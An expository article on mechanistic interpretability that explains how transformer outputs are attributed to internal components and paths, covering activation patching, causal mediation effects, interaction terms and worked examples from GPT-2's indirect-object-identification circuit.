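# Attributing a neural network's output to overlapping internal pathways

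## Components, paths and what it means to attribute an output

A neural network is a mathematical function built from a very large number of simple operations. A training procedure adjusts the numerical settings of these operations until the function performs some task well. The designers choose the procedure and the general layout but not what each part ends up doing, so anyone who wants to know why a trained network produced a certain output has to study its parts after training. The field that does this is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

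Attribution assigns scores to the things that shaped an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts it by what receives the score. Feature attribution scores pieces of the input, such as words or pixels; data attribution scores training examples; and component attribution scores the network's internal parts. Scoring the internal parts is difficult because they feed into one another, and the amount that one part accounts for can depend on what the others are doing.

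### A transformer as a graph

A computational graph represents each part of a network as a node, with an arrow wherever one part's output can enter another part's calculation. The arrows run only forwards, from input to output. A component is any part that the analyst chooses to treat as one node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks as the usual nodes, with single neurons or learned features as finer alternatives. A path is a chain of connected components from input to output. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that someone claims is responsible for a particular behaviour.

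Most of the work on component attribution concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then carries one such vector per token position through all its layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP block, a small conventional network that works on one position at a time. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight in deciding what to copy. Heads and MLP blocks alike take their input from the stream and add their result back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew the consequence that the stream is at every point a plain sum:

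final stream = token embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The embedding is the vector the token started with. A last matrix converts the final stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because components only add to the stream, each one can use what any earlier component added, however many layers lie between them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore draws the graph with a possible arrow from every component to every later one.

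That makes for a great many paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did the count for image classifiers with the same additive design. With three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃ and input y₀, the output is

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

A route can go through or skip each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that much of this research relies on, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. In each layer, a route can go through one of the 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP block or past it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, routes through the model, before counting token positions.

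However, these routes cannot simply be added up. Three blocks give eight routes, but the formula for y₃ has only four terms. Getting eight terms would require splitting f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) into f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)), which is valid only if f₂ is linear. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) states the general result that a linear residual network of L blocks is exactly a sum over 2^L paths, whereas the stream of a nonlinear one unrolls into a number of terms that grows only in proportion to depth. Elhage and colleagues get an exact sum over paths by leaving out the MLP blocks and normalisation steps and freezing every head's attention weights, which makes the rest of the model linear. A complete transformer has no such ready-made sum, so a method that assigns an amount to each path needs a further rule.

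The share of paths that run through a block also doesn't measure how much the block matters. Deleting any one block removes half of all paths, but Veit and colleagues found that this made no noticeable difference to performance for most of the blocks in their 110-layer classifier.

### Patching, ablation and the logit difference

To find out what a component contributes, researchers interfere with it. The basic experiment is patching, which replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with the value it takes on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give a compact example. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The experimenter

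1. runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the activations;
2. runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output;
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, this time with the stored clean activation in place of one component's own.

If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The language and the fact that a place name comes next are the same in both runs, so a component that handles only such shared features will show no effect, even if it is essential.

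Step 3, called denoising, restores one component to its clean value while the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt. The keep-one effect is the resulting change in output from step 2. The opposite procedure, noising, puts one corrupted activation into an otherwise clean run and measures the remove-one effect. A component's context is the state of all the other components during a test, so noising and denoising test the same component in opposite contexts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two procedures are not symmetric and can give very different results.

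Ablation removes a component's information without a matched second prompt. It sets the activation to zero, to an average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input. This replacement is the baseline for every score, and the choice of baseline can change the results. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, swapping the key word for a similar one and adding random noise to its embedding. When a larger GPT-2 model had to recall facts, the peak MLP effect was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. On a second task, the two methods picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushes the model outside the range of inputs on which its mechanisms work normally.

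Then there is the question of what to measure at the output. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one: logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). Zhang and Nanda rescale it as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. A component that raises all city names equally drops out of the subtraction. More important for attribution, the logit difference is close to a linear function of the final stream. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream, each component's output adds its own amount to it. Probabilities behave much less well: Heimersheim and Nanda point out that raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024)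 also recommends the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that suppress the right answer. The measure has a weakness of its own. A patch that merely damages the model makes it indifferent between the two answers, and on the corrupted prompt that looks like partial recovery.

### The IOI task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a recurring example in this literature. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of them. They worked backwards from the logits, mainly with path patching, a variant of patching that confines the change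 to chosen connections. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads are labelled by layer and head number, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it ("went") |
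| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that copied information to locate the first, and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, pass on the signal so that the name-mover heads avoid "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
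| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Add little in normal running; take over when the name-mover heads are out of action |

Wang and colleagues' baseline was each head's average activation over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name should come next but removes which name is repeated. They had found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average value. When they set every head outside the circuit to this baseline, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

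Wang and colleagues never intervened on the MLP blocks in their circuit analysis, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore only part of the computation, and they account for the behaviour when the rest of the model is working.

### One table behind every intervention

All these experiments have a common form. Let N be the full set of parts under study. For any subset S, let v(S) be the output, say the mean logit difference, when the parts in S are intact and all others sit at the baseline. Wang and colleagues use this quantity to score their circuits. With n parts, v is a table of 2ⁿ entries, and an intervention amounts to looking up a few of them:

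- The remove-one effect of part i is v(N) − v(N without i).
- The keep-one effect of part i is v({i}) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.
- The effect of removing a group K is v(N) − v(N without K).
- A test of whether a circuit C suffices compares v(C) with v(N).

Noising the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time gives 145 entries of the table, including the run with no heads noised. The full table has about 2 × 10⁴³ entries, one for each subset of heads. A table for only the 26 heads in the circuit would still have about 67 million. Path patching fits the same scheme, with connections instead of components as the parts.

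The experimenter must define "intact" for the entries to be well defined. In Wang and colleagues' circuit scores, an intact head recomputes its output from whatever input it receives, which may include other heads' baseline values. In denoising, the experimenter sets the restored head to its stored activation from the clean run, which already reflects everything upstream of it in that run. Restoring only a late component can therefore recover behaviour that the component could never have produced alone. The two conventions produce different tables, and their entries should not be mixed.

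Full tables exist only for small cases, and Wang and colleagues supply a nice one. The S-inhibition heads send two signals about the repeated name: where it first stood (position) and which name it is (token). By patching in outputs from altered sentences, they could make either signal point to the wrong name. Taking the wrong signals as the baseline, the table is:

| Signals intact | v(S) |
|---|---|
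| position and token | 3.55 |
| position only | 1.77 |
| token only | −0.99 |
| neither | −3.16 |

The position signal contributes 4.54 when the token signal is intact (3.55 + 0.99) and 4.93 when it is not (1.77 + 3.16). The token signal contributes 1.78 when the position signal is intact and 2.17 when it is not.

### Three meanings of "additive"

Writers on attribution use "additive" for at least three different things, and confusing them makes some methods look better justified than they are.

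Additive behaviour is a property of the network in which each part has the same effect in every context, so the separate effects sum to the joint effect. The two signals are close to additive, since their remove-one effects sum to 6.32 and their joint effect is 6.71. Wang and colleagues fit their whole set of measurements with the sum of a position term and a token term, with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference. Component outputs add up in the residual stream, but this does not guarantee additive behaviour, because later components process the sum in non-linear ways.

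A set of scores is complete if the scores sum exactly to the output change being explained, v(N) − v(∅). (Wang and colleagues use "completeness" differently, to mean that a circuit still behaves like the full model when the same heads are removed from both.) Scores can be complete even when the behaviour is not additive. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an output of 1, so v(∅) = 0 and v is 1 for the other three subsets of heads. Each head has an effect of 1 when the other is patched and 0 when the other is intact. Scores of ½ and ½ sum to 1, but so do 0.9 and 0.1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either pair.

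The third meaning comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, whose method for dividing a joint payoff among players, the Shapley value, is now common in attribution. If the tables of two games with the same players are added entry by entry, one of his axioms requires each player's score in the combined game to equal the sum of that player's scores in the two games. In the IOI task, the logit of "Mary" equals the logit difference plus the logit of "John", so a head's score for the "Mary" logit must equal its score for the difference plus its score for the "John" logit. The axiom relates scores across outputs and does not require the scores of different heads to sum to any particular value. Remove-one effects always satisfy it because they are differences between table entries, but in the example of the two interchangeable heads they are 0 and 0 while the total is 1.

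Four kinds of overlap make it hard to divide an output among paths, and the IOI circuit has all of them. Paths share parts when they run through the same component, as the routes from the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads both run through the S-inhibition heads. Parts are redundant when one can replace another, so that removing either alone changes little, as with the name-mover heads and their backups. Parts are synergistic when they produce an effect together that they don't produce separately. For example, an induction head needs a previous-token head to supply the information it matches on. Parts cancel when they push the output in opposite directions, as the name-mover and negative name-mover heads do, so the total can be small even when the individual effects are large.

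## Why the effects of separate interventions do not sum

Two components are enough to make separate effects miss the total. Suppose that the output depends on two activations, M₁ and M₂, as

Y = M₁ + M₂ + M₁·M₂

and that both activations are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Then Y is 0 when neither is intact, 1 when only one is, and 3 when both are, so the total change is 3. Restoring either activation alone raises Y from 0 to 1, which gives keep-one effects of 1 and 1. Patching either alone lowers Y from 3 to 1, which gives remove-one effects of 2 and 2. Neither pair sums to 3, and a count by term shows why:

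| Term | Total change | Sum of keep-one effects | Sum of remove-one effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M₁·M₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All terms | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The product of two activations is zero unless both are on. Restoring only one leaves the product at zero, so the sum of the keep-one effects leaves it out. Removing either one makes the product zero, so the sum of the remove-one effects includes it twice.

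The size of the discrepancy is the interaction,

I = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

which here is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. For any two parts, the keep-one effects sum to the total minus I and the remove-one effects sum to the total plus I. Redundant parts have a negative interaction. When either of two heads is enough to produce an output of 1, I is −1, so the keep-one effects sum to 2 and the remove-one effects to 0, with the true total of 1 in between. The nearly additive position and token signals in the IOI task have an interaction of only −0.39. With more parts the miscounting gets worse, since a product of k activations enters k remove-one effects and no keep-one effect.

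### Direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists faced this problem before anyone patched a neural network. The review *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives an example of the question that Robins and Sander Greenland formalised in 1992: if giving up smoking prevents heart attacks, what fraction of the effect runs through a pathway that does not involve high blood pressure? They called this part the pure direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) renamed it the natural direct effect and added a matching indirect effect.

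Let X be a cause that changes from a reference value x* to x, and let M be a mediator, a variable that X affects and that in turn affects the outcome Y. Write M(x) for the value that M takes under x, and Y(x, M(x*)) for the outcome when X is x but M keeps the value it would have had under x*. For a single case,

- total effect: TE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))
- natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))
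- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Studies of populations average these quantities over people.

Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. A patient might take aspirin only when treated with the drug, and the drug might help her only when she takes aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, because it is defined with her aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug doesn't work without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero. The drug cures her, but neither effect includes this benefit, because it comes entirely from the interaction between the drug and aspirin. Pearl contrasts these effects with a controlled direct effect, which holds aspirin at a level the experimenter chooses. For this patient, it is positive at any level above zero. The indirect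 effect has no controlled version, because holding variables fixed cannot block the direct link from the drug to the disease.

Pearl also proved a relation that holds without any assumption of additivity:

TE(x* → x) = NIE(x* → x) − NDE(x → x*)

The total effect (TE) equals the natural indirect effect (NIE) minus the natural direct effect (NDE) of the reverse change. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so TE = NIE + NDE. In a nonlinear system, this sum can fail because an effect can depend on its starting point. The indirect effect is measured from the original input, and the reverse direct effect from the changed one. In the two-activation example, suppose M₁ is the mediator and M₂ carries everything else. Switching M₁ from 0 to 1 while M₂ stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the indirect effect is 1. With M₁ held at 1, switching M₂ back from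 1 to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the reverse direct effect is −2. The total effect is therefore 1 − (−2) = 3, which is the keep-one effect of M₁ plus the remove-one effect of M₂.

In a patching experiment, X is the prompt (x when clean, x* when corrupted) and M is a component's activation. The keep-one effect is then Pearl's natural indirect effect. The remove-one effect, Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)), is what Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect.

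These effects are much easier to measure in a neural network than in a patient. To find Y(x, M(x*)) for a treated patient, a doctor would have to know how much aspirin the patient would have taken without the treatment, and nobody can treat and not treat the same person at the same time. Much of Pearl's paper therefore concerns the assumptions under which averages of such quantities can be recovered from data. An experimenter can run a network on both prompts repeatedly and compute all of these effects directly, but measurement can't determine which of them should count as the component's contribution.

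### Effects along chosen paths

Direct and indirect effects split the routes from X to Y into two bundles. Pearl generalised them to any selection of paths. Take a model with three equations, z = f_Z(x), w = f_W(z, x) and y = f_Y(z, w), and suppose the question is how much of the effect of X runs along X → Z → W → Y. Holding Z or W constant would cut this path as well as the others. The solution is to fix single inputs to single functions. W receives the new z but the old x, and Y receives the new w but the old z:

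f_Y(z*, f_W(f_Z(x), x*)) − f_Y(z*, w*)

where z* and w* are the values under x*. In general, every function receives current values along the selected arrows and reference values along all others, and the path-specific effect is the total effect of X in this modified model.

Measuring an effect along only selected paths can require one variable to have two values at once. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) give the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia that patients treat with antibiotics. Measuring AZT's effect on survival without the effect of those antibiotics requires pneumonia to have its with-AZT value where it directly affects survival and its without-AZT value where it leads to the prescription. They proved that even unlimited experiments on patients cannot determine such an effect. The same problem arises whenever a variable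 on a selected path also has an excluded path to the outcome.

In a transformer that is the normal situation, because anything a component adds to the residual stream is available to every later component. But here the experimenter can simply hand different values of the same activation to different readers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this into a general procedure by giving each path its own copy of the input. Their example is a two-layer residual network,

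G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Wherever several parts of the network use the same intermediate result, they duplicate the calculation that leads to it, all the way back to the input. The formula then has one separate input for each path:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four places have the same value, this is the original network. Feeding a different prompt into x₃ alone changes only what passes through f₀ and then f₁. If the clean run is the reference, the result is Pearl's path-specific effect.

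Giving each path a separate copy of the input isolates the paths but does not make their effects additive. Let f₀(x) = x and f₁(a) = a², so that the output is (x₃ + x₂)² + x₁ + x₀. Changing all four copies from 0 to 1 increases the output by 6. Switching on one path at a time gives an effect of 1 for each path, for a sum of 4. Switching off one path at a time while the others stay on gives an effect of 3 for each of the two paths into f₁ and 1 for each of the other two, for a sum of 8. The effects do not sum to 6 because f₁ squares x₃ + x₂, which makes the effect of each path into f₁ depend on the other, even when their inputs are copied separately.

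### Path patching in practice

GPT-2 small has far too many paths for anyone to write out a copy of the input for each. The version of path patching that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI task handles a whole bundle of paths in four runs. It measures how a sending head h influences a set of receivers, which can be the inputs of later heads or the final residual stream. The experimenter

1. runs the original prompt and stores all activations;
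2. runs the altered prompt, with three unrelated names, and stores those activations too;
3. runs the original prompt with h set to its altered activation and every other head frozen at its original one, lets the MLP blocks and normalisation steps recompute, and records what the receivers compute;
4. runs the original prompt again with only the receivers set to these recorded values, lets everything after them recompute, and compares the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

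Freezing the other heads in step 3 closes every route from h to the receivers that passes through another head. Routes through MLP blocks stay open, so the "direct" effects in Wang and colleagues' results can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads. Step 4 then lets the change in the receivers spread normally. This procedure identified the name-mover and negative name-mover heads when the receiver was the final stream, and the S-inhibition heads when the receiver was the name-movers' queries (the vectors that, together with the keys, determine where a head attends). Each score is a remove-one effect for one bundle of paths, measured while the rest of the model runs on clean values, so it depends on context in the same way as the remove-one effect of a whole component.

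Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test claims about which paths matter. They feed a different input to every path that is unimportant under a hypothesis and measure how much the output changes. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of the average change to the average change under a weaker hypothesis.

One path-patching experiment studied two induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. An attention head has three inputs: the query, the key that the query is matched against, and the value that the head copies. For each input, the experiment tested the hypothesis that a few named paths were the important ones by patching the rest, and compared the result with patching all paths through the two heads. The hypothesis about the value explained 64.1% of the effect, the one about the query 48.7%, and the one about the key 53.3%. Imposing all three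 at once explained only 28.2%. The unexplained shares of the separate tests add up to 134%, while the joint test leaves 72% unexplained.

Some of that mismatch comes from the measure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged absolute changes in the model's loss (its prediction error). Adding up these averages can overstate the combined effect even in a perfectly additive network, because opposite changes cancel when the interventions are made together but not when they are made separately. The figures therefore don't measure how much the three inputs interact, but they do show that a researcher cannot infer the quality of a combined hypothesis from separate tests of its parts.

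### Many exact ways to split one total

Switching the paths from their reference values to their new values one after another produces successive changes in the output that sum to the total effect, whatever the function is. In the two-activation example, switching M₁ first attributes 1 to M₁ and 2 to M₂, while switching M₂ first attributes 2 to M₁ and 1 to M₂. Both splits sum to the total, but the order of switching determines which activation appears to matter more.

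*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) considers how to divide the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure among paths through body mass, a liver enzyme and everything else. With two mediators, where one can affect the other, there are four paths, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two-layer network. Each path's effect depends on whether each of the other three is at its old or new value, so it has eight versions, making 32 in all. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. Only 24 of these always sum to the total effect, one for each order in which the four paths can be switched from old to new values. Three mediators make eight paths, which can be switched in 40,320 orders. Many orders may give the same split. In the example with the square, the 24 orders produce only two different splits because only two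 of the paths interact.

The order in which paths are switched determines the context in which each is measured. The first path is measured with all the others at the reference value and the last with all the others switched, and the interaction between two paths is counted in the later one's effect. Daniel and colleagues call the choice of order somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. They see a case for measuring a path with all the others at reference when comparing a new treatment with the standard one, because the standard treatment is a natural state to measure from. But a decomposition that sums to the total effect can contain only one such all-reference effect. An earlier study computed the all-reference effect of every path and reported each as a proportion of their sum, which in general is not the total effect. It is hard to see what would favour one order for a neural network, since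 a forward pass uses all the paths and doesn't switch them on one by one.

Averaging over the 24 orders avoids choosing one. Daniel and colleagues define a summary effect for each path as a weighted average of its eight versions. The versions with the other three paths all at reference or all switched get a weight of ¼ each, and the six in between get 1/12 each. The Shapley value would use the same weights for four players. The averages sum to the total, but Daniel and colleagues know of no intuitive interpretation for them with two or more mediators. They recommend also reporting how much the versions vary, since the average alone does not show this.

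Another option is to leave the interaction as a separate item. Tyler VanderWeele proposed a four-way decomposition in 2014, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives its formulas. It uses a fixed reference level m* for the mediator:

- controlled direct effect: Y(x, m*) − Y(x*, m*)
- reference interaction: Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) − Y(x, m*) + Y(x*, m*)
- mediated interaction: Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*, M(x*))
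- pure indirect effect: Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Suppose that Y = X + M + X·M, that m* is 0, and that X rises from 0 to 1, which raises M from 1 to 2. Y then rises from 1 to 5, and each of the four parts contributes 1 to this increase. The product X·M rises from 0 to 2. The reference interaction is the half of that rise that would have happened even if M had stayed at 1. The mediated interaction is the other half, which required X to raise M as well.

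The reference interaction depends on the baseline m*. When an experimenter patches a component with its value from the corrupted prompt, m* equals M(x*) and the reference interaction is zero. Under zero ablation, m* is 0, which is usually not M(x*), so the decomposition includes a reference interaction that comes from the choice of baseline.

### Interaction in GPT-2's attention heads

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, applied this analysis to activation patching. For each component they compute

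INT = remove-one effect − keep-one effect

which is VanderWeele's mediated interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, meaning the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Their names for the effects differ from Pearl's. They call the remove-one effect the natural indirect effect, and the keep-one effect, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect, the pure indirect effect.

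They also derive what determines its size. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the two prompts. INT is zero if either change is zero, or if the rest of the network is linear in that region. It also tends to be small when the prompts are nearly alike.

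Measurements on GPT-2 small are consistent with this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by the effect of removing only that head, then by the effect of keeping only that head, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 when the original and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15, so these two standard experiments would give nearly unrelated lists of important heads.

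Benchmarks may hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the right answer is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was practically zero for every component and prompt pair. A method can do well on these programs without being tested on the interactions found in a trained model.

The IOI circuit shows what INT looks like head by head. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. Some of their averages, in units of logit difference and rounded, are:

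| Head | Class | Keep-one | Remove-one | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of all 144 heads by keep-one effect but only twelfth by remove-one effect. Restoring its clean activation adds the right name directly to the residual stream, but removing it has little effect while the rest of the model is working. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone gives the later heads almost nothing to use. All nine of them rank among the top 26 heads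 by remove-one effect, but only head 5.5 does by keep-one effect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the keep-one effect as the effect that flows exclusively through the component. This is correct in that everything bypassing the component stays at its corrupted value. But the corrupted values are also a context, one in which the heads that detect the repeated name seem to do nothing. Subtracting INT from a remove-one score therefore gives the component's effect when the rest of the network is corrupted instead of clean, which is no truer a score.

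### Interactions between heads

Studies of circuits usually remove heads in groups, and then the heads in a group also interact with one another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that for any set C of components,

effect of removing C = sum of remove-one effects + sum of cross-interactions

with one cross-interaction, xINT, for every subset of two or more components in C. For a pair,

xINT(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

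The cross-interaction of a subset larger than a pair is its joint effect minus the remove-one effects of its members and the cross-interactions of all smaller subsets within it. A set of 26 heads has 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets in all.

INT and xINT can have opposite signs. In the example Y = M₁ + M₂ + M₁·M₂, INT for either activation is +1, but their cross-interaction (xINT) is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. This is because INT compares the total with effects measured from the corrupted end, while xINT compares it with effects measured from the clean end. Two helpful parts that depend on each other have positive INT and negative xINT. A positive xINT between helpful parts means that each matters more when the other is removed, as with a backup.

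Summing the published figures for the 26 circuit heads gives values for the terms in the theorem. The keep-one effects sum to 3.51 and the INT terms to 2.15, so the remove-one effects sum to 5.66. Removing all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, which leaves −0.91 for all the cross-interactions. This total is small because larger negative and positive interactions partly cancel. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Together they sum to −3.49. This fits the circuit's layout, in which the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads detect. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name-mover sum to +2.62.

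Those eight positive values do not indicate backups. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the remove-one effects of the negative name-movers shrink by about half, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. The negative heads depend on head 8.6, but because they are harmful, their effects are negative. Weakening those effects brings them closer to zero, which makes the cross-interaction positive. Distinguishing this dependence from redundancy requires knowing whether each head helps or hurts, as well as the sign of the interaction.

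The backup heads are a harder test for INT. As its label suggests, head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name-movers are removed. Its INT is almost exactly zero, so this reversal can't be detected from that score alone. Conversely, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have the negative INT that Vaidvanathan and colleagues associate with backups, yet removing the name-movers changes their remove-one effects by at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues had selected the backup heads by their direct effects on the logits after mean ablation, so the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. Still, a negative INT shows only that a head contributes less in a clean context than in a corrupted one, not which other heads are responsible.

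The effect of removing a whole group of heads can also change sign, depending on which other heads have been removed. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed. As a result, removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference less (3.68) than removing the 26 circuit heads alone (4.75). This was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

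The same calculation works for MLP blocks. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the model's score on this task by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum by a cross-interaction of 0.216. Earlier work described the early MLP blocks as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. The positive cross-interaction suggests that these two blocks perform some of the same functions.

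Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argued that medical researchers should treat mediated interaction as information, not as a statistical nuisance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of patching, and the IOI results partly support them. INT sorts many of the heads by role, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues could recognise this pattern because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles by other means, and few circuits have been labelled in this way. The values also depend on the choice of prompts. Most of the interaction disappears when the two names are swapped instead of replaced. Even with the same type of prompt, the keep-one effect for 22 of the 26 heads varies across prompt pairs by more than its average size. INT also does not replace the search through combinations of heads, but Vaidvanathan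 and colleagues suggest using it to narrow that search, because checking every combination is infeasible for current models.

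## Redundant components, jointly needed components and self-repair

Testing components one at a time can produce a wrong total, and it can also give an important component a score of zero. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains when this happens by sorting the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. Suppose components A₁ and A₂ both feed into a component B.

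- In an AND gate, B is active only if A₁ and A₂ are both active.
- In an OR gate, B is active if at least one of them is.
- In an ADDER gate, B's activation is the sum of what A₁ and A₂ contribute.

Chen and colleagues built each gate into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, that output constants. Each head outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. B receives their sum x and computes ReLU(x − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR and ReLU(x) for ADDER, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Removing a head sets its output to zero.

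| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both intact | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Output with only A₁ intact | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only A₂ intact | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Output with neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove-one effects of A₁ and A₂ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1.5 |
| Keep-one effects of A₁ and A₂ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Removing either input of an AND gate switches the gate off, so remove-one tests find both inputs. Keep-one tests find neither, because restoring one input has no effect while the other is missing. For an OR gate, keep-one tests find both inputs, because either alone switches the gate on, but remove-one tests find neither, because the remaining input keeps it on. Both tests find the inputs of an ADDER gate, because each input has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

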